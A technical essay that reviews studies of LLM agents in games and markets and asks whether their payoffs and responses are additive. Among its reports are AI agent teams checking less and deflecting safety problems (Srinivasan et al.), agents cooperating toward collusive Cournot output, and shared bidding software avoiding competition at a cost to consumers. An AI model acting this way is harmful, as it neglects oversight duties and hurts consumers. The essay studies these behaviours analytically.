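The 50 GPT-5 agents forecast too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. With no history, the agents had a typical error (root mean square) of 6.7 participants when *β* was 0.25 and 14.0 when it was 0.75. The correct answers were evenly spaced from 0 to 50, so always guessing 25 would have given an error of 17.1. GPT-5 did only a little better than that when network effects were strong (*β* = 0.75).

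Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger network effects make coordination harder. Part of the added difficulty may come from the equilibrium's greater sensitivity to price. If the *m* agents with the highest values take part, the last of them has a value of 50 − *m* and gains about *βm* from the others, so it breaks even at a price of about 50 − (1 − *β*)*m*. Raising the price by 1 therefore removes about 1.3 participants when *β* is 0.25 and 4 when it is 0.75. The same misjudgement of how price affects participation leads to an error three times as large in the second case.

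History helped when prices had moved steadily in one direction. With the longest history, the errors fell to between 2 and 3 for weak network effects and to about 5 for strong ones. When prices alternated above and below a middle value as they converged on it, the error with strong effects was still 13.9. These differences reflect how well GPT-5 extrapolates from a record. The agents learned only the totals, so the experiment gives no evidence of a non-additive payoff or response.

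### Sharing a resource and competing on quantity

A game that divides a fixed resource in proportion to bids has non-additive payoffs. Suppose an agent values the whole resource at 2 and bids 1. Its payoff is 1 if nobody else bids, 0 if one other agent also bids 1, and −1/3 if two others do. The mixed second difference is −1/3 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2/3, because the first rival lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the second lowers it by only 1/3.

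Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran this game with agents based on Gemini Pro. When prompted to seek the highest profit in the current round, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. With a different prompt, two agents lowered their bids together over successive rounds until they were close to the best joint outcome. That prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone, along with advice to bid well below the equilibrium and punish opponents who took advantage. Because the agents were following this advice, the result is weaker evidence than if they had discovered cooperation themselves.

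The result also can't bear on additivity, because the game had only two agents, so there was no second rival whose actions could matter.

The second game was a Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities and everyone's output lowers the common price. Yao and colleagues used a linear version, in which each unit a rival produces lowers an agent's profit by the same amount whatever the other rivals produce, so payoffs are additive. Two identical agents began at the equilibrium quantity of 5 each. One cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, which maximises their joint profit. Each then earned 28.1 instead of 25. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce, the other returned to 5, then resumed cooperating after its partner cut back.

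Groups of more than two agents continued to cooperate when they could see one another's choices, but behaved "somewhat erratically" when they saw only the total. Yao and colleagues consider this difference irrational, because an agent's payoff depends on its rivals' choices only through their total. They suggest that the models have a built-in notion of fairness.

The agents who saw only the total also didn't know how many rivals they had, which is a simpler explanation. An agent can find its own best response from the total alone, but to cooperate it must know its share of the best joint output. With a value of 15, that share is 3.75 for two agents and 1.5 for five. The experiment shows that these agents' responses depended on information that did not affect their immediate payoffs, but not that their responses to several rivals weren't additive.

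### Teams and shared resources

Two studies from November 2026 compared groups of agents with a single agent. In one of them, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams could act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help.

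This is a change in response, because the presence of teammates altered what an agent did about a problem. A comparison between one agent and a team can't show whether the change is additive, that is, whether a second teammate reduces checking by as much as the first. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the payoffs are additive, though in such work they probably aren't. If one careful check is enough to catch a flaw, a second check of the same code adds nothing.

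In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues studied four simulated settings with shared resources. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A polymatrix game in which every pair of agents plays a Prisoner's Dilemma can produce the same result, because separate agents defect while a single agent acting for everyone would cooperate. The finding is therefore evidence of conflicting interests, but not of non-additive payoffs or responses.

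### What synergy measures

Some researchers have tried to detect group effects directly from records of what agents did. They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic.

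Redundant information is available from either source, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose two people flip fair coins and the target is whether the coins match. One coin alone gives no information about the answer, but both together determine it, so there is one bit of synergy. Measuring the information from each source alone and from both together gives only three equations for four unknowns, which are the redundant information, the synergistic information, and the information unique to each source. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of redundancy, and their estimates of synergy depend on it.

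*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the method to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Success is not additive, because if two agents must each raise their number by 1 to reach the target, neither change alone makes the group succeed.

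Riedl tested three prompts with 200 groups each. One gave only the rules, another added personas, and the last also told agents to think about what others might do. Groups succeeded about equally often with all three. Under each prompt, Riedl found more synergy between pairs of agents than in shuffled data.

A score for the whole group was also higher than in shuffled data. This score is the information that the group's error carries about its next error, minus the information that each agent's guess carries separately about that next error. But only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would normally produce, so the evidence depends on combining the groups.

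Riedl also tested whether three agents together predicted the group's next error better than the best pair among them. The gain was slightly positive with the plain prompt, which Riedl attributes to passing coincidences, and close to zero when the agents had personas, with or without the instruction to think about others. With that instruction, three agents' guesses did predict the next error, but the best pair's guesses predicted it almost as well. Although the payoff was non-additive by design, this test showed little sign that behaviour depended on three agents at once.

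Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue for a general standard under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This standard makes claims of emergence easier to dispute, because anyone who makes one has to specify the parts, the target and the timescale.

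But even an additive loss can involve synergy in this sense. Suppose two drivers each escape the inspector with probability 1/2, independently, and the inspector loses 1 for each escape, so the loss is additive. Knowing what happened to both drivers gives 1.5 bits of information about the loss, while knowing what happened to only one gives 0.5. The separate amounts add up to 1 bit, so at least 0.5 bits must be synergistic. If one driver escapes, the loss is 1 or 2 depending on whether the other does too.

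The target in Riedl's group score has the same form, because a group's error is the sum of its members' guesses minus the hidden number. Comparisons with shuffled data make chance a less likely explanation of a positive score, but they don't make the score a test of additivity. Such scores can show that agents' actions carry information jointly, but not whether a polymatrix model would fit.

### An index that is the same for every model

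In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from ten companies on a simulated forum. Agents discussed whether people should always state their confidence and number their reasons in technical discussions. The researchers placed the agents in random pairs, in groups of three or five, or in groups that all contained the same central agent.

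The paper's main index, the Hyperedge Irreducibility Score, is meant to show whether a group discussion is more than a hub addressing an audience. The score was 0.000 for all 22 models in random pairs, and in the other arrangements it was nearly identical across models within each round of experiments. Lu and colleagues present this as central evidence that the structure of interaction, not the agents' ability, limits collective behaviour.

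In these experiments, the researchers decided which agents joined which discussion threads, and this fixed the index before any model wrote anything. For each thread, the index depends only on how many threads each participant joined, and it equals 1 when they all joined the same number. If one member of a five-agent thread joined six threads and the others joined one each, the formula gives 0.5.

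The value for random pairs is even less informative, because the formula excludes threads with fewer than three participants, leaving nothing to average. For a set of corporate emails between pairs of people, the same paper lists the index as not applicable instead of zero.

Under identical conditions, average support for the proposed norm ended near zero among GLM-5 agents and near complete adoption among GPT-5.4 agents. This is evidence that the choice of model matters even when the pattern of interaction is the same.

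The paper also reports 1,040 simulations with simple programmed agents, in which group discussion had a sharp tipping point. When 5% of agents started with the norm, adoption reached 91% in random pairs but only 2% in groups of three. When 15% started with it, adoption in groups of three reached 97%. The difference between pairs and groups comes from the programmed rules. In a pair, an adopter converted the other agent with probability 5%. In a group of three, one adopter had no effect but two always converted the third agent, so the mixed second difference of the chance of adopting is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The simulations show what follows from a strongly non-additive response, but they are not evidence that language models respond this way.

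### What pairwise statistics miss

Someone who exposed these programmed agents to one adopter at a time in groups of three would see no effect. Records of group behaviour can be just as misleading if researchers analyse the agents two at a time. Suppose three agents each flip a fair coin, and an alarm sounds when the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the results doesn't help predict whether the alarm sounds, so every pairwise measure of dependence is zero, even though the three results together completely determine the alarm.

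Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the standard test for synergy between pairs can't detect such effects. The score for the whole group can respond to synergy among any number of agents, but it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it, so it may be negative even when synergy exists. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources because the number of parts grows extremely fast.

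The triplet test also has limitations. Riedl reduced each agent's guesses to high or low and took the median over all 120 sets of three agents in a group, and that median could hide a strong effect among a few agents. A gain over the best pair would not prove a joint effect either, since three agents that each hold a different piece of information would also produce a gain.

Experiments that control what the other agents do avoid many of these problems. In the alarm example, suppose the third coin stays on tails while the other two vary. The alarm sounds if exactly one of those two shows heads, but not if both or neither do, so the mixed second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Fixing the third coin reveals this interaction, which was invisible in random play.

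The same approach would work for a language-model agent's responses. Researchers could replace its neighbours with scripts, run every combination of their actions many times, and check whether the neighbours' effects on the log odds of the agent's choices are additive. Four neighbours with two possible actions each give 16 combinations. None of these studies ran such a test, but the tables behind the simulations by Passaro and colleagues contain much of the data required. They list each model's choice probabilities for every memory it could have, including memories that differ in one or two past encounters.

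## Which deployed systems are close to additive

The rules of a deployed system often determine its agents' payoffs, so anyone who knows the rules can check for additivity before collecting data. In each row of the table, one agent keeps its action fixed while two others change theirs, and *D* is the mixed second difference of the first agent's payoff.

| Setting | What the agent receives | *D* |
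|---|---|---|
| Separate purchases | Value minus price, added over deals | 0 |
| Purchases linked by a budget or a single need | Value of what it ends up with, minus prices | Often below 0 |
| Output competition, straight-line demand | Quantity × price, minus cost | 0 |
| Output competition, curved demand | Quantity × price, minus cost | Generally not 0 |
| Auction with one winner | Value minus price if it wins, otherwise 0 | Above 0 if either rival alone could outbid it |
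| Shared server, light load | Value of its requests, minus delay | Close to 0 |
| Shared server, near capacity | Value of its requests, minus delay | Far below 0 |
| Product that needs every part | The product's value if all parts work | The product's full value |

### Buying and negotiating in pairs

When a buyer's agent makes unconnected deals, its payoff is the sum of value minus price over those deals. Suppose two sellers each have an item worth $80 to the buyer, and each either offers it at $60 or holds it back. The buyer accepts every offer. It gains $0 from no offers, $20 from one and $40 from two, so *D* is 40 − 20 − 20 + 0 = 0.

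With a budget of $100, the buyer can afford only one item, so the second offer adds nothing and *D* is 20 − 20 − 20 + 0 = −20. *D* is also −20 if the buyer needs only one item and stops after the first purchase. If it buys the second item anyway, it pays $120 for something worth $80, and *D* falls to −80. A seller with a single item faces the same kind of link, because it can't sell the item twice.

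Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with both kinds of link. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without asking people to approve them, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. Each person made fewer than three purchases on average, at about $22 each, so the budget probably constrained few of them. Competition for single items mattered more, as when an agent in one run asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing buyers bid it up to $65. The value of a deal can also depend heavily on what else the buyer owns. For example, another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

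Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These figures measure the effect of one agent's model on a deal. A test of additivity for a seller facing two buyers would need all four combinations of the buyers' models, with the seller's model unchanged. The two all-Opus runs repeat one combination, so the four runs cover at most three of the four. Negotiations also vary by chance, so each combination would need many runs.

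### Auctions with one winner

An agent values an item at 10 and bids 6, and two rivals each bid 5 or 7. If both rivals bid 5, the agent wins and gains 4. If either bids 7, it gains nothing. *D* is therefore 0 − 0 − 0 + 4 = 4, so any additive approximation is wrong by at least 1 for some pair of rival bids, which is a quarter of the agent's maximum gain.

Making the winner pay the second-highest bid reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the agent bids its full value of 10, it gains 5 when both rivals bid 5 and 3 otherwise, so *D* is 3 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 2. A race to respond has the same structure as a first-price auction. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), buyers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so once one faster rival had beaten a slow seller, a second would make little difference to that seller.

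Electricity auctions have many winners, but the price they all receive depends on everyone's bids. Suppose a battery sells one unit at a price of 50. If one of two rivals withholds its power, another plant fills the gap and the price stays at 50. If both withhold, the price rises to 300. The battery's *D* is 300 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 250.

Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied real bids that software submits for large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. Market records show these bids at five-minute intervals. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. Eschenbaum changed one battery's bids at a time, then used a copy of the market's clearing program to recalculate the price and every battery's profit. The copy reproduced actual prices with a median error of $0.05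 per megawatt-hour.

In the evening peak, batteries did not make profitable sales that would have lowered the profits of other firms' batteries using the same software. The bids were almost what they would have been if one firm had owned all those batteries, but only where the software provider controlled more than about 30% of the capacity bidding near the market price. Grouping batteries with different providers, matched for number and size, explained the bids less well. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year.

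The finding concerns how the software responds to other batteries, and the 30% threshold doesn't show that payoffs are non-additive. Each recalculation changed one battery and held all other bids fixed, so the study measured the effects of single batteries but not the joint effect of two. The study does show that a model treating every battery as an independent agent can be wrong about who makes the decisions.

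### Competing on output

In a Cournot game, if firm *i* produces *qᵢ*, total output is *Q* and the price is *p*(*Q*), the firm's profit is

*qᵢ* *p*(*Q*) − *Cᵢ*(*qᵢ*),

where *Cᵢ* is its cost. When demand is linear, *p*(*Q*) = *a* − *bQ*, and the profit becomes

*qᵢ*(*a* − *bqᵢ*) − *Cᵢ*(*qᵢ*) − Σⱼ *b* *qᵢ* *qⱼ*, summed over the rivals *j*.

Each rival has its own term in the firm's payoff, so the game is polymatrix. *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* (2011) extends this to products that are only partly interchangeable by giving each rival's output its own weight. The firm's cost can take any form, because it depends only on the firm's own action.

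For any demand curve, suppose two rivals raise their output by *h* and *k*. Then

*D* = *qᵢ* [*p*(*Q* + *h* + *k*) − *p*(*Q* + *h*) − *p*(*Q* + *k*) + *p*(*Q*)].

For a continuous price curve, the bracket is zero for all increases exactly when the curve is a straight line. Suppose the price is instead curved, with *p* = 100 − *Q*², and three firms each produce 2. If two of them each raise output by 1, the third firm's *D* is 2 × (36 − 51 − 51 + 64) = −4. A linear demand curve also stops being straight if the price reaches zero and can fall no further.

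*Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi, 2026) models firms that sell in several markets, with different competitors in each. A single potential function describes all the firms' incentives when demand is linear, but may not exist when demand is curved. The table shows how hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium when the price is a polynomial that falls more steeply as output grows and each firm's cost is a convex quadratic function of its deliveries. "Hard" in the table means PPAD-hard at some fixed error.

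| Degree of the price polynomial | Two firms per market | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| 4 | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| 5 | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| 6 or more | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Equilibria can be hard to find when payoffs are additive and fast to find when they aren't. With at most two firms in each market, every market is an edge game, so payoffs are additive whatever the shape of the demand curve, but equilibria are still hard to find at degree 6. With cubic demand and ten firms in a market, payoffs aren't additive, but a fast method exists. The demand curve bends gently enough for the firms' incentives to satisfy a condition called monotonicity, which lets Anagnostides and colleagues' algorithm solve the problem. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi also found a fast method for every degree when a firm's cost depends only on its total output.

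### Competing on price

When firms set prices, additivity depends on how customers choose. If a rival's price increase sends a firm the same number of extra customers whatever other rivals charge, the firm's profit is its margin times a sum over rivals, and *D* is zero. If all customers go to the cheapest seller, the market works like an auction.

According to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), simple rule-based pricing tools remain far more common in online retail than AI ones. It cites a 2017 European Commission finding that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software. Even a simple rule can respond to rivals non-additively. Suppose a program charges one cent less than the cheapest rival, and two rivals each cut their price from $10 to $8. Either cut alone lowers the program's price from $9.99 to $7.99, and the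 other cut then changes nothing, so the mixed second difference of its price is $2. Anyone who can read the rule can work this out without an experiment.

German petrol stations provide field evidence about more complex software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that in markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if every station adopted pricing software. In an article with the same title, team members Clark and Ershov (2023) put the rise at almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted it.

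If this pattern held exactly in three-station markets, a station with the software would gain 40% if both rivals also had it and nothing otherwise, so *D* would be 40 percentage points. But the published comparison combines markets of two and three stations, and a two-station market has no third agent to affect the pair. The researchers also had to infer adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures shifted within four weeks.

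Even if adoption has a joint effect, profits could still be additive in prices. Choosing software means choosing a plan for reacting to others, and plans can have joint effects even when each day's profit is a sum over pairs. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which makes cutting prices less attractive. Plans also had joint effects in pairwise showdown when players could copy one another.

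### Shared computing capacity

An agent that sends *qᵢ* requests a second to a shared server gains some value from them and loses time to delay. If each request takes *t*(*Q*) at a total load of *Q*, the agent's payoff is

*vᵢ*(*qᵢ*) − *c* *qᵢ* *t*(*Q*),

where *c* is the cost of waiting. This is the Cournot formula with a delay that rises instead of a price that falls, so the same algebra applies. The game is additive if delay grows linearly with load.

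Real queues behave roughly like this only at light loads. In the simplest queueing model, the average delay in seconds is 1 divided by the spare capacity in requests per second. The table is for a server that can handle 100 requests a second and currently receives 30. It shows how the average delay changes when two other agents each send more requests while the first agent's load stays the same.

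| Extra requests from each | Delay before | After one increase | After both | *D* of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a second | 14.3 ms | 15.4 ms | 16.7 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 30 a second | 14.3 ms | 25 ms | 100 ms | 64.3 ms |

For the larger increases, adding up the separate effects would predict a delay of about 36 milliseconds, roughly a third of the true figure. An operator can avoid the joint effect by reserving a separate share of the server for each agent, but this leaves some capacity idle. If agents choose among several servers with linear delays, their payoffs remain additive, because every other agent on the same server adds a fixed amount of delay.

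### Software that needs every part

Suppose three agents each write one part of a program worth *V* to each of them, and the program works only if all three parts do. When the first agent's part works, that agent receives *V* if both other parts work and 0 otherwise. *D* is *V* − 0 − 0 + 0 = *V*, so an additive model must be wrong by at least *V*/4 for some combination of working and failing parts. If a customer instead pays for each part separately, *D* is zero.

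Small improvements to a reliable team are nearly additive even when the program needs every part to work. Suppose a program has three parts, one that always works and two that each work with probability 0.9, so the program works 81% of the time. Raising one of these probabilities to 0.99 increases that to 89.1%, and raising both increases it to 98.01%. Adding the two separate gains of 8.1 points to 81% gives 97.2%, which is only 0.81 points too low. A manager could use an additive model to decide which agent to improve, but not which to remove, since the program fails without any one of its parts.

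### Records from a social network of agents

Moltbook is a forum designed for AI agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month in January and February 2026. They found that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of particular communities.

A forum has no payoff rule of its own. If an agent's payoff is the number of upvotes it receives, the payoff is additive because it is a sum with one term for each voter. An agent's decision to vote may still depend on how several others have voted, but that dependence is in how agents choose their actions, not in the payoff function.

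Moltbook's public records can't be used to tell whether its agents' interactions are close to additive. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) points out that the records don't show how much of the activity came from people prompting their agents. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that a reply shows an association in conversation, not a cause, and recommends controlled simulations that vary prompts, models, memory and rules of interaction. If two agents post and a third then changes its view, the records don't show what the third would have done if only one of them had posted.

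### Estimating influence from votes

Researchers have estimated pairwise influences among people from similar records by assuming that the influences add up. In a linear influence game, each player chooses +1 or −1, such as yes or no in a vote, and player *i* receives

*xᵢ*(Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* *xⱼ* − *bᵢ*).

The weight *wᵢⱼ* is the influence of *j* on *i*, and *bᵢ* is the support that *i* needs before voting yes. Multiplying out gives one term for each of the other players, so this is a polymatrix game with two actions.

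In *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, Honorio and Ortiz (2012) fitted such games to US Senate votes from 1989 to 2010. Their method chooses weights under which each senator's vote is a good response to the others' votes. Barack Obama's estimated influence on Republicans rose in the last sessions, while John McCain's estimated influence on both parties fell.

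Ghoshal and Honorio (2017), in *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity*, extended the approach to any number of actions. They predict each player's action from the other players' actions, using log odds to which each other player contributes separately. A penalty sets most players' contributions to zero, and the remaining players are taken as the neighbours. For *p* players with *m* actions and at most *d* neighbours each, the number of observations that guarantees success grows with *m*⁴*d*⁴ log(*pd*), so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies it by about 16, while doubling the number of players hardly changes it. For linear influence games, the method in *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2017) needs only about *d*² log *p* observations.

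Applied to Supreme Court rulings, the method found a liberal bloc and a conservative bloc. The fitted game had some equilibria in which all the justices agreed and others in which the blocs opposed each other. In the Senate, the method separated the parties and grouped senators from the same state or region. In United Nations votes, it grouped Arab League countries together and did the same for Southeast Asian countries.

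These results are plausible, but the data don't fully determine the fitted networks. Ghoshal and Honorio aim to recover the game's pure equilibria, not its network, because different networks can have the same equilibria. For example, two senators who always vote alike may be influencing each other, or both may be following their party leader. The method also assumes each equilibrium appears in the data more often than any non-equilibrium outcome. Even unlimited data leave some error in the estimated payoffs, because players may not choose according to the formula used to fit those payoffs.

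A method that assumes influences add up will fit a polymatrix game to any set of votes, so the fit alone is not evidence of additivity. A researcher could add terms for groups of three voters and check whether they improve predictions of votes left out of the fitting. This would test whether responses are additive, but not whether payoffs are.

### What choices can and cannot reveal

*A Theory of Network Games Part I* (Root and Sadler, 2026) gives tests of additivity that use only an agent's preferences among actions. One condition is that a given change in an opponent's action can shift the agent's preference between two of its own actions in only one direction, whatever the other opponents do.

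Suppose three agents can join a job that needs exactly two workers, and each gains by joining only if exactly one other has joined. No additive payoff can produce these preferences, because the third agent's arrival makes the first want to join if the second is absent but stay away if the second is present.

The shared service that fails with three users passes this test, although its payoffs aren't additive. An agent prefers to use the service unless both others do, so an extra user can only discourage it. Staying away always gives 0, so an agent's choice depends only on the sign of its payoff from using the service. The best additive table for the game has different numbers from the real payoffs but the same signs, so it leads to the same choices, and an observer who saw only those choices couldn't tell the two games apart.

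The two games can lead an agent to different choices when it is uncertain what the others will do. If one fair coin flip decides whether the other two agents both use the service or both stay away, using it earns either 1 or −2 in the real game, an average of −0.5, and either 1.75 or −1.25 in the additive game, an average of 0.25. An agent that knew about the coin but not how it landed would stay away in the real game and use the service in the additive one.

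A model that matches an agent's choices may also get its welfare wrong. Root and Sadler give an example in which an additive payoff leads to the same choices as a non-additive one, but the agent benefits from higher actions by its opponents under one payoff and loses from them under the other. Estimates based on choices can therefore be good enough for predicting pure-strategy equilibria but misleading about who gains and loses.

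### The logs a test would need

None of these field studies tested AI agents for additivity by changing two agents' actions separately and together while holding a third agent's action fixed. The studies also did not cover agents on shared servers or software teams in which every part has to work.

Testing directly whether payoffs are additive requires a log of every agent's actions, including decisions to do nothing, and of each agent's payoff on its own scale. The log should also include the conditions at the time, such as demand, remaining budgets and server load. Otherwise, a rise in demand that leads two agents to raise their prices together could look like a joint effect of their actions. Assigning their actions at random avoids this. The log should also show which agents share a model, a provider or a source of random numbers, because such agents may not choose independently.

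Joint effects take more data to measure than separate ones. If each of the four combinations runs *n* times and payoffs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of *D* is 2σ/√*n*. Reducing it to a tenth of σ takes 400 runs per combination, or 1,600 in total, for one pair of agents and one action of the third. A test of responses needs the same four combinations, but the third agent must be free to choose its action, and the log must record the information it had when it chose.

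Electricity markets are the easiest place to start, because researchers can use the clearing rules to calculate payoffs from recorded bids without a new experiment. Eschenbaum recalculated intervals with a single battery's bids changed. A researcher who did this separately for two batteries in the same interval would need only one more calculation, with both batteries' bids changed, to find *D* for every other battery in the region.
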